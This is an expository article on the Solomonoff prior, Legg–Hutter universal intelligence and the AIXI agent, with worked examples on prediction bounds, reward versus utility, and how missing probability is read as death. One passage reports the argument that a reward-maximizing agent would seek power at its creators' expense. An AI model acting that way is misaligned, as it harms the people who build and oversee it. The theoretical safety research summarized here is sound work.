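# The Solomonoff prior as a measure of machine intelligence, and the danger of an agent that starts with no knowledge

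## Predicting with every computable hypothesis at once

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence is available. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and the weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, outlined the idea in a technical report in 1960 and published its central theorem in 1978. Theorists treat the prior as an ideal standard for inductive reasoning, which uses past observations to predict the future. From 2000 onward, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to agents that act, most notably an ideal agent named AIXI. With Shane Legg, he also proposed defining machine intelligence as an agent's average success over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. An agent that maximizes this average starts with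 no knowledge of its world, and it may make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough to avoid it.

Solomonoff began from a gap in Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It does not specify which hypotheses to consider or what weights to start from. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace his interest to the University of Chicago, where he knew the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to derive probabilities from logic alone. They also describe an exchange at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, thought that every mathematical problem came down to finding the input from which a given machine computes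 a desired output. Solomonoff offered an apparent counterexample, the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning. Most questions about the future fit that form once someone has written the observations as a string of symbols.

### Programs and their lengths

Favouring simple hypotheses requires a measure of simplicity, and Solomonoff used the length of a computer program. In 1936, Alan Turing had described an idealized computer, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other from a coded description of it. An ordinary programming language has the same power, given enough memory. The reference machine is the universal machine or language chosen at the outset for measuring all lengths.

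The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine $U$ produce it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. A program for the random digits has to contain the digits, so it is about as long as its output. This measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached it independently in 1963–64. Solomonoff had reached it some years earlier as a by-product of his work on prediction.

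A program of $n$ bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$. If every string of bits counted as a program, the $2^n$ strings of each length would together weigh 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. In his 1960 report, Solomonoff dealt with this by adding an ad hoc correction factor. The later and cleaner solution is to admit only self-delimiting programs, whose end is recognizable from the program itself, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 has this property, and its weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. The weights of a self-delimiting set never add up to more than 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly to produce bits, the chance that the sequence starts with a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. Since no program is the beginning of another, the sequence can start with at most one of them, so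 these chances add up to at most 1.

A hypothesis $\nu$ therefore gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, but no hypothesis starts with zero weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest one.

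### Two definitions of the prior

The first definition needs only a machine and a coin. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a universal machine with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and a working tape, and supplies the input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

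$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x\ldots} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer output $x$ if their last bit were removed. No minimal program for $x$ is a prefix of another, so their probabilities can be added.

This recipe favors simple strings, meaning those with short programs, without any explicit rule about simplicity. If all inputs of some great length are equally likely, a 10-bit program begins 1,024 times as many of them as a 20-bit program does, because it leaves ten more bits free. The preference for short programs thus follows from treating all inputs alike. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. The argument assumes, though, that the random bits fed to this particular machine are the right things to treat alike.

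The second definition is a weighted mixture. Let $\nu$ range over the computable hypotheses, including those that assign probabilities short of certainty, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that $\nu$ gives to $x$. Then

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Roughly, the first bits of a random input can happen to encode a hypothesis, and the remaining bits then supply the randomness that the hypothesis needs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) contains a more general version of the result, in which the class of all such mixtures is the same as the class of priors obtained from universal machines.

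Some programs print a string such as 0101 and then run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts toward 0101 but not toward 01010 or 01011, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of 0101. Mathematicians call a function with this shortfall a semimeasure, and the mixture includes semimeasures too. Solomonoff disliked the shortfall and preferred to rescale the probabilities so that they add up. Gács and Vitányi report that he had a long technical argument about this with Leonid Levin, who gave the theory its modern form.

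Nobody can compute $M(x)$, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print $x$, and no general procedure can determine this. One can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding the weight of each program when it prints $x$. The running total never falls and gets as close to $M(x)$ as one likes, but nobody can tell how close it is at any stage. Prediction is harder still, because the chance of the next bit is a ratio of two values of $M$, and errors in approximating them can make the estimated ratio too high or too low.

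Solomonoff accepted this as necessary for what he called completeness, the guarantee of finding any describable regularity in the data. A short argument supports him by showing that every computable predictor misses some computable pattern. Given any such predictor, a program can run it at every step and print whichever bit it gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence follows a strict rule, and its program is hardly longer than the predictor's own, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

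### One update by hand

Two hypotheses are enough to show how this works. Suppose "alternating 0 and 1, starting with 0" has weight 1/8, as if its shortest program were three bits long, and "fair coin" has weight 1/16. Real programs are longer, but only the ratio of the weights matters here. The data are 0101.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of 0101 | Product | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
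| Alternating | 1/8 | 1 | 32/256 | 32/33 |
| Fair coin | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/33 |

The alternating hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 0, and the coin hypothesis assigns it 1/2. The mixture therefore assigns it 32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2 = 65/66, or about 98.5%.

The odds started at 2 to 1 in favour of alternation. Each bit that fitted the pattern doubled them, because the coin hypothesis had given that bit only an even chance, and four doublings make 32 to 1. A one-bit difference in program length has the same effect on the odds as one such observation. If the fifth bit is 1, the weight of the alternating hypothesis drops to zero and the coin hypothesis has all the weight of the pair. The full prior, however, includes infinitely many other hypotheses. "Alternate for four bits, then print only 1s" fits 01011, but it starts with less weight than plain alternation because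 its program also has to specify where the switch comes.

### Dominance and the bound on errors

The mixture is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. For each hypothesis, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis gives it, however long the sequence is. In the example, alternation alone contributes 1/8 to the probability of 0101, so the total from the two hypotheses, 33/256, cannot be less than 1/8. Gács and Vitányi credit the general observation to Levin and call it crucial for every later theorem on the subject.

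A limit on prediction errors follows in a few lines when the true sequence comes from a deterministic program of $K$ bits. That program gives every beginning of the sequence probability 1, so by dominance the prior gives every beginning at least $2^{-K}$. But the probability of a long beginning is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each successive bit. If those probabilities kept falling well short of 1, the product would sink below the floor of $2^{-K}$. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $1-p$ is never more than $-\ln p$, one gets

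$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K \ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. For a program of 100 bits, the shortfalls from certainty add up to less than 70 over the entire infinite sequence.

The proof for sources that involve chance came later. Solomonoff (1964) acknowledged in the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* that the paper presented few rigorous results, and the theorem came fourteen years later. If a computable probability distribution with a program of $b$ bits generates the data, the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the prior's probability for the next bit and the true one is below $b \ln \sqrt{2}$, or about $0.35\,b$. The abstract of the 1978 paper, reprinted in Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, gives the bound as $-\frac{1}{2}\ln C$, where $C$ is the dominance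 constant. Setting $C = 2^{-b}$ gives the same figure.

The cumulative error of conventional statistical methods grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of observations. Solomonoff attributed the difference to the assumption that the source has a finite description, whereas the usual statistical models have parameters with infinitely many digits. Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The predictions converge to near-certainty on the digits of π and to 1/2 on the random bits. Cumulative squared error remains the usual measure. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies the robustness of learned approximations to the ideal predictor, uses it as the primary criterion.

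The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. After $n$ ones in a row, the prior's probability for a 0 is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which does not fall steadily as $n$ grows. Rathmanner and Hutter note that it is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description, so a rule that stops producing ones there is simpler. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the data one will ever see, nothing rules out a mistake at every step. The bound applies only to sources that some program can describe. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a weak restriction, since every physical system known to them obeys laws that a computer with access to true randomness could compute.

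### Changing the reference machine

All these numbers depend on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose $U$ and $V$ are two universal machines. Since $U$ can imitate $V$, there is an interpreter, a program of some fixed length, that lets $U$ run anything written for $V$. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest $V$-program for $x$ gives a $U$-program for $x$, so the complexity of $x$ on $U$ is at most its complexity on $V$ plus the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. Hence there is a constant $c$, the same for every $x$, such that

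$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

Solomonoff proved a version of this in his early papers. Kolmogorov found it independently and called it the basic discovery. He wrote that a change of method "leads only to the addition of a bounded term".

This is reassuring for prediction, because a 100-bit interpreter raises the limit on total squared error by about 35, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) goes further and says that in the long run Solomonoff's method succeeds even with terrible choices of machine.

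The constant itself has no upper bound, however. For any string, someone can design a universal machine on which that string has complexity 1 by building the string into the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss such machines as pathological and propose to use only "natural" ones, those that have a short interpreter on some agreed standard machine, but they admit that no agreed standard exists. A shift of 100 bits in length can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. For this reason, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* treats the prior as a collection of priors, one for each universal machine. A predictor can overcome such a factor with enough data, but Leike and Hutter show that no comparable guarantee can hold for an agent that acts under the prior.

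### From predicting to acting

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a sequence predictor's guesses don't affect the next bit. The theory therefore needs a few more terms to describe agents. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. In Leike and Hutter's setup, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at step $t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, so it already includes everything the agent will learn and how it will respond.

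A hypothesis is now a computable description of how the world responds to what the agent does. Given a sequence of actions, it assigns probabilities to sequences of percepts, with the one restriction that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. "The observation repeats the last action" is a hypothesis with a very short program. The mixture keeps its form:

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$$

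The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the agent supplies. The probabilities of the next percept can still sum to less than one, and Leike and Hutter mention that the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the chance that the agent dies. Their results don't depend on which interpretation is used.

Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, and then there is no comparing one policy with another. Discounting removes the problem by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by a factor $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted total, divided by the sum of the factors so that it lies between 0 and 1:

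$$V^\pi_\nu = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, r_t\Bigr]$$

If the factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. A reward of 1 for three steps and nothing afterwards has value 7/8, while nothing for three steps and then 1 forever has value 1/8. The factors determine how much the distant future counts. If they are all zero after some step $m$, the agent has a finite lifetime, and rewards after $m$ don't affect its value.

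Dominance still holds for an agent, but it guarantees less than it does for a predictor. A predictor can test every hypothesis in the mixture against each new bit, whereas an agent can test hypotheses only on the actions it has taken. Suppose the hypothesis that pulling a certain lever yields reward has weight 1/8, the hypothesis that pulling it yields nothing has weight 1/16, and the two agree about everything else. Until the agent pulls the lever, the odds stay at 2 to 1 however many steps pass, and they depend only on the lengths of the two programs.

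How much this matters depends on what the prior already contains. After any history, the updated weights can serve as the prior for whatever follows. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who has drawn ten black balls from an urn, who can be described either as ten draws into an experiment or as starting a new one with a prior that already favors black. An agent "with a Solomonoff prior" could therefore know nothing about the world or have already learned from centuries of human records. A blank prior is a Solomonoff prior that has not been updated on any knowledge of the actual world. Conditional complexity, written $K(x \mid y)$, expresses the difference in bits. It is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when the machine also receives $y$ as input. A long, irregular sequence repeated forever has high complexity on its own but very low complexity given a single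 copy of the sequence. Similarly, an accurate description of life on Earth takes few extra bits given an encyclopedia, but under a blank prior the program must encode the whole description.

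## Scoring an agent by its expected utility over all environments

Once every computable environment has a weight and every policy has a value in each environment, an agent can be given a single score by multiplying its value in each environment by that environment's weight and adding the results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and settled on the working definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula.

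### The value of a policy in one environment

Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent a goal. They considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent could have only one. Explaining the goal in language would require more understanding than even a dog has. So the environment sends a number, the reward, with each observation, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The reward shapes the agent's behaviour as a trainer's treats shape an animal's. Because the goal belongs to the environment, the same agent may face chess in one environment and a maze in another.

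The first example is a guessing game. At each step the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads before they settle. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time and each of the other two guesses a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of the tosses and one head in 32%, so an agent that keeps guessing one earns half of what it could. A better policy is to count the outcomes and switch to guessing two when two heads come up more often.

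Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid discount factors because the choice of factors can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step from the start, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per step. The explorer's total catches up at step 640. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the steady agent's weighted average reward is 0.9 and the explorer's is about 0.21. If each counts for only 0.01% less, the steady agent's average is still 0.9, but the explorer's is about 0.99.

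Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. The value of a policy is then simply its expected total reward:

$$V^\pi_\nu = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\Bigr] \le 1$$

The total reward in each environment is limited, and the trade-off between early and late reward is part of the environment itself. A game that gives a reward of $2^{-t}$ for a correct guess at step $t$ qualifies, but one that gives 1 for every correct guess forever doesn't, because its total reward can grow without limit.

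### The weighted sum

The sum covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can compute. A computer could not run an environment without a finite description, so nobody could test an agent in it. The environments can still be random, since a very short program can compute the probabilities of fair coin tosses.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, as in the Solomonoff prior, so that agents do better on average by applying Occam's razor, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. The player does not know that the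 questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

The full definition is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^\pi_\nu$$

Researchers call this number Legg–Hutter intelligence. It lies between 0 and 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no value exceeds 1.

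$K$ measures the length of the shortest description of an environment, not how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment would be easy if it gave the maximum reward for every action, even if no agent ever worked out its structure. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that have no effect on reward.

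This example shows how the weights determine which of two policies scores higher overall. Environment A has a two-bit program, so its weight is 1/4, and environment B has a five-bit program, so its weight is 1/32. Policy $p$ scores 0.9 in A and 0 in B. Policy $q$ scores 0.8 in A and 1 in B.

| | Value in A | Value in B | Score if B has weight 1/32 | Score if B has weight 1/128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
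| Policy $p$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Policy $q$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.208 |

Policy $q$ gives up 0.1 in A to gain 1 in B, so it ranks above $p$ only if B has more than a tenth of A's weight. At 1/32, B has an eighth of A's weight, so $q$ ranks higher. If B's program were one bit longer, B would have a sixteenth of A's weight, and $p$ would rank higher. The example leaves out every other environment. Together these could have a weight of up to 23/32, so a slight difference between $p$ and $q$ in them could outweigh the gap of 0.006.

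### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter test the formula against intuition by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random fails to exploit any regularity and scores low, although some environments give high rewards whatever it does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but fails almost everywhere else, so its score is also very low. An agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher than both.

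That agent fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the last one, since it doesn't relate its actions to each other. An agent that keeps statistics on its last two steps succeeds there, but it still considers only the next reward. This makes it do poorly in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a sixteenth of the reward that sliding down would give at the same step, climbing gives nothing, and all rewards halve with each step. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent has to look two rewards ahead to see this. Each improvement in memory or foresight raises the score, as one would hope.

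More complex agents are usually hard to rank. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. People would exploit the structure of very simple environments, but much of the brain specializes in signals from human sense organs, and most computable environments don't produce such signals. $K$ is also uncomputable, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. A practical test can only sample environments and estimate their complexity.

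*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the formula ignores how much computation the agent needs. An agent that reacts at once and one that thinks for a million years between steps get the same score if they choose the same actions. The formula also measures performance from scratch, weighting environments by a prior that contains no knowledge of the world, so an environment that resembles Earth counts for very little. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions replacing $K(\nu)$ with a conditional complexity to make the score reflect world knowledge.

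### AIXI, the policy with the highest score

The value of a policy in an environment is a sum over possible histories, in which each history contributes its probability times its total reward. It makes no difference whether one computes this sum for each environment and then adds up the results with their weights, or first mixes the probabilities and computes the sum once:

$$\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

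Here $\xi$ is the mixture of all the hypotheses, so an agent gets the highest score by acting optimally in a single environment, the mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI this way and points out that it is Bayes-optimal by definition.

The agent came before the score. Hutter described AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, together with a ranking of policies by their expected reward under $\xi$. His longer account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), starts with an agent that knows its environment. If the environment is deterministic and the agent's lifetime is finite, the agent can in principle find the best policy by trying them all. Hutter then replaces the known environment with the mixture $\xi$. Legg and Hutter derived their score from his ranking, so AIXI comes first by construction, and its position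 is no evidence that the score measures intelligence. The case that it does has to rest on the informal definition of intelligence and on whether the rankings of ordinary agents look right.

For an agent that lives until step $m$, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl(r_t + \cdots + r_m\bigr)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

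The formula alternates between maximizing over actions, which are all the agent controls, and summing over percepts. Each sum is an average weighted by the mixture's probabilities. One evaluates the formula from right to left, starting with the last action and working back to the present. The order of the maxima and sums matters because the agent will already have seen $e_t$ when it chooses $a_{t+1}$, so its plan can differ for each possible percept.

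This leads AIXI to explore without a separate instruction to do so. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 per pull under one hypothesis and nothing under another, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the first, while a button always gives 3/4. With one step left, the button is better, since the lever gives only 2/3 on average. With two steps left, pressing the button twice gives 3/2, the highest average reward for any sequence of actions fixed in advance. But if the agent pulls the lever first, it learns which hypothesis is right. With probability 2/3 it gets 1 and pulls again for another 1, and with probability 1/3 it gets nothing and switches to the button. The average is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 19/12, or about 1.58. This exceeds the best fixed sequence by 1/12, which is the value of the information from the first pull.

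*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates AIXI's guarantee as the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. A policy designed for a particular environment may do better there than AIXI. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) stresses that the guarantee holds only if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. Both AIXI and the score also assume that the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only signals with it.

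AIXI is uncomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that, for any chosen margin, a suitably defined version of AIXI has a limit-computable policy within that margin of the optimum. This means a program can keep revising its answer for the policy's next action and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has done so. Hutter's computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, is limited to policies with programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ units of time per step. Its computing time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, so it doubles with each additional bit.

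### Utility in place of reward

AIXI maximizes a numerical reward that it receives from outside. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) see this as a reason to look for alternatives. They say such an agent would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. They would prefer a class of agents whose final goals a designer can specify.

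A utility function $u$ assigns a number to the entire history of actions and percepts, and the agent maximizes the expected value of $u$ instead of expected total reward. Discounted reward is the special case $u = \sum_t \gamma_t r_t$. Earlier work had partly made this change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each finite history and discounts these utilities over time. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes Laurent Orseau's "utility agents", which have a built-in bounded utility function and need no reward signal. Some of them seek knowledge, because their utility depends on how much they learn about the environment from a percept.

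In the fully general setting, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can cash in once, at any step $t$, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$. Cashing in at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 100 it earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. To rule this out, they require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility of the whole to any desired precision. The example violates this condition because, however long the agent has waited, its utility may still turn out to be 0 or nearly 1. Discounted reward satisfies it because what happens after a late enough step barely changes the total. An optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

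Fixing $u$ also changes what the score means. It now measures how well a policy serves one goal in many environments, whereas the goal in Legg and Hutter's sum varies with the environment, so a high score there shows an ability to serve many goals. A knowledge-seeking agent could be optimal by its own utility function and do badly by reward. Two agents with different utility functions therefore no longer have a common scale, unless we score both with one of those functions.

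Another response is to keep reward but not have people choose it. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the Legg–Hutter measure needs a reward function supplied from outside. His substitute, intervention complexity, derives the reward from the environment once someone has chosen which resource to count, such as program length, execution time or energy. He considers it natural because it is derived from the environment, universal, minimal and sensitive, and because it favors achievement. He also splits intelligence into competence, which is the agent's performance compared with the best an oracle could achieve, and learning efficiency, which is how fast competence grows with experience.

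McCane proves that intervention complexity is computable in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, but uncomputable if it is program length and no oracle is available. He presents the result as a family of canonical rewards, one for each resource, so someone must still choose the resource, though this is a narrower choice than that of an arbitrary reward function. Legg and Hutter could also reply that their sum already includes every computable way of assigning reward, each as part of some environment. And an agent cannot learn what people want from a reward that needs no normative input from them, which was Wyeth and Hutter's reason for abandoning reward.

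### When a hypothesis stops predicting

The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing one. Wyeth and Hutter explain that nobody can filter these programs out, so the mixture has to include them. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the problem by admitting only environments whose probabilities add up to 1. The standard definition of AIXI has no such restriction, so strictly speaking AIXI maximizes the sum over a larger class of hypotheses.

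The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ also add up to less than 1, but this doesn't affect how policies rank, because rescaling the weights would multiply every policy's score by the same factor. The probability missing within a hypothesis, however, can depend on what the agent does. One action may send the program into an endless loop while another does not, so how we treat the missing probability can change which action is best.

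*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) attributes the gap to algorithms that do not halt, while *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes it to interaction that may end at a finite time. It isn't obvious that a program's failure to halt should represent the end of an interaction, which is an event in the world.

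Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it should. If no percept arrives, the history stops and the agent never acts again, which they call death. Its probability after history $h$ and action $a$ is the missing part:

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

They prove that every policy has the same value if the missing probability $L_\nu$ is instead assigned to entering a state where the reward is always 0. The agent therefore behaves as though death had a reward of zero, even though nobody specified that reward.

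Because death has an implicit value of 0, shifting every reward by the same amount can change whether an agent chooses to live. Suppose an agent can either keep living, with a reward of 0.3 per step, or take an action that certainly kills it. With discount factors that sum to 1, living is worth 0.3 and death 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward ordinarily changes no preference, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers the value of living to −0.7 but leaves death at 0, so the agent kills itself. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are all negative. They tentatively suggest using this result as a safety device, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they concede that such an agent would be dangerous in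 its own way.

AIXI has to learn about the risk of death from experience, and surviving can make it underestimate that risk. Suppose one hypothesis gives each step a 1/2 chance of death, and a second, safe hypothesis predicts the same percepts without the risk. Each step the agent survives doubles the odds in favour of the safe hypothesis, so ten steps offset the lower prior of a program that is ten bits longer. This happens even if the danger is real, because only death would be evidence against the safe hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero along the path it takes. Its beliefs about other paths need not change. If the only danger is a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that it would be fatal.

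Even if missing probability is death, there is a question about the reward an agent collected beforehand. The formula with alternating maxima and sums multiplies a history's total reward by the probability of getting all the way to step $m$. A history that breaks off earlier contributes nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes a proof that, for this reason, the original definition of AIXI's value does not maximize expected reward when probability is missing. The recursive definition in *On the Computability of AIXI* does, because it counts each reward as it arrives:

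$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h, a)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r_t + V(h a e)\bigr)$$

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the lost probability as ignorance instead: the world continues, but the hypothesis doesn't predict how. The missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history, so the hypothesis represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning that probability. Statisticians call this a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter value each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest such value.

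Their "perilous" environment shows the difference. A safe action pays 1, and a risky action pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe is worth 1 however one treats the loss. Always taking the risk has a value that depends entirely on the treatment:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
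| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, and earlier rewards count only if the agent survives to the end | 1 | 0 |
| Death, and earlier rewards count | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 2/3 is the sum of $2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t}$ over all steps, since the agent has a chance of $2^{-t}$ of receiving the reward at step $t$. If the missing probability instead represents ignorance, the interaction never ends, and the agent receives a reward of at least 1 at every step because the only rewards are 1 and 2. That guarantees a value of 1, and the extra 1 for each successful risk adds 1/4 + 1/16 + ⋯ = 1/3. So an agent plays safe if it equates missing probability with death, but takes the risk if it treats it as ignorance. Rescaling, Solomonoff's preferred remedy, removes the danger.

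Subtracting 1 from both rewards changes the first preference but not the second. The safe action now gives a reward of 0 and the risky one a reward of 1. Always playing safe is worth 0 and always taking the risk is worth 1/3 on either reading, so the agent that equates the loss with death switches to the risky action. Such shifts don't change how policies rank by their worst case, because subtracting a constant from every possible outcome lowers every policy's minimum by that constant.

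The two readings agree whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, as in the usual convention of rewards from 0 to 1, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, just as death does. They disagree if rewards run from −1 to 0. Death is then the best possible outcome under the death reading. Under the worst-case reading, the agent assumes a reward of −1 at every later step, so it avoids the actions that Martin and colleagues' agent would seek out.

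Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some form of rescaling has a better philosophical justification. Their worst-case value has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate it from below for any continuous, non-negative utility function that can itself be approximated from below. If the missing probability is instead treated as a chance of death, this generally fails once rewards can be negative. The designer of a general utility function must then also specify how good it is for a history to end at each point where it might.

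## Turning the definition into a test

Legg–Hutter intelligence is uncomputable, so a practical test can only estimate it. Yet Legg and Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that a definition of intelligence should ideally lead to an effective test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a prototype test by replacing each infinite or uncomputable part of the definition with something a computer can handle.

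### From a sum to a sample

Instead of going through every environment, the tester draws programs at random, tossing a fair coin for each bit as in the coin-tossing definition of the Solomonoff prior. The sample therefore already reflects the simplicity weights, and the tester only has to take a plain average:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

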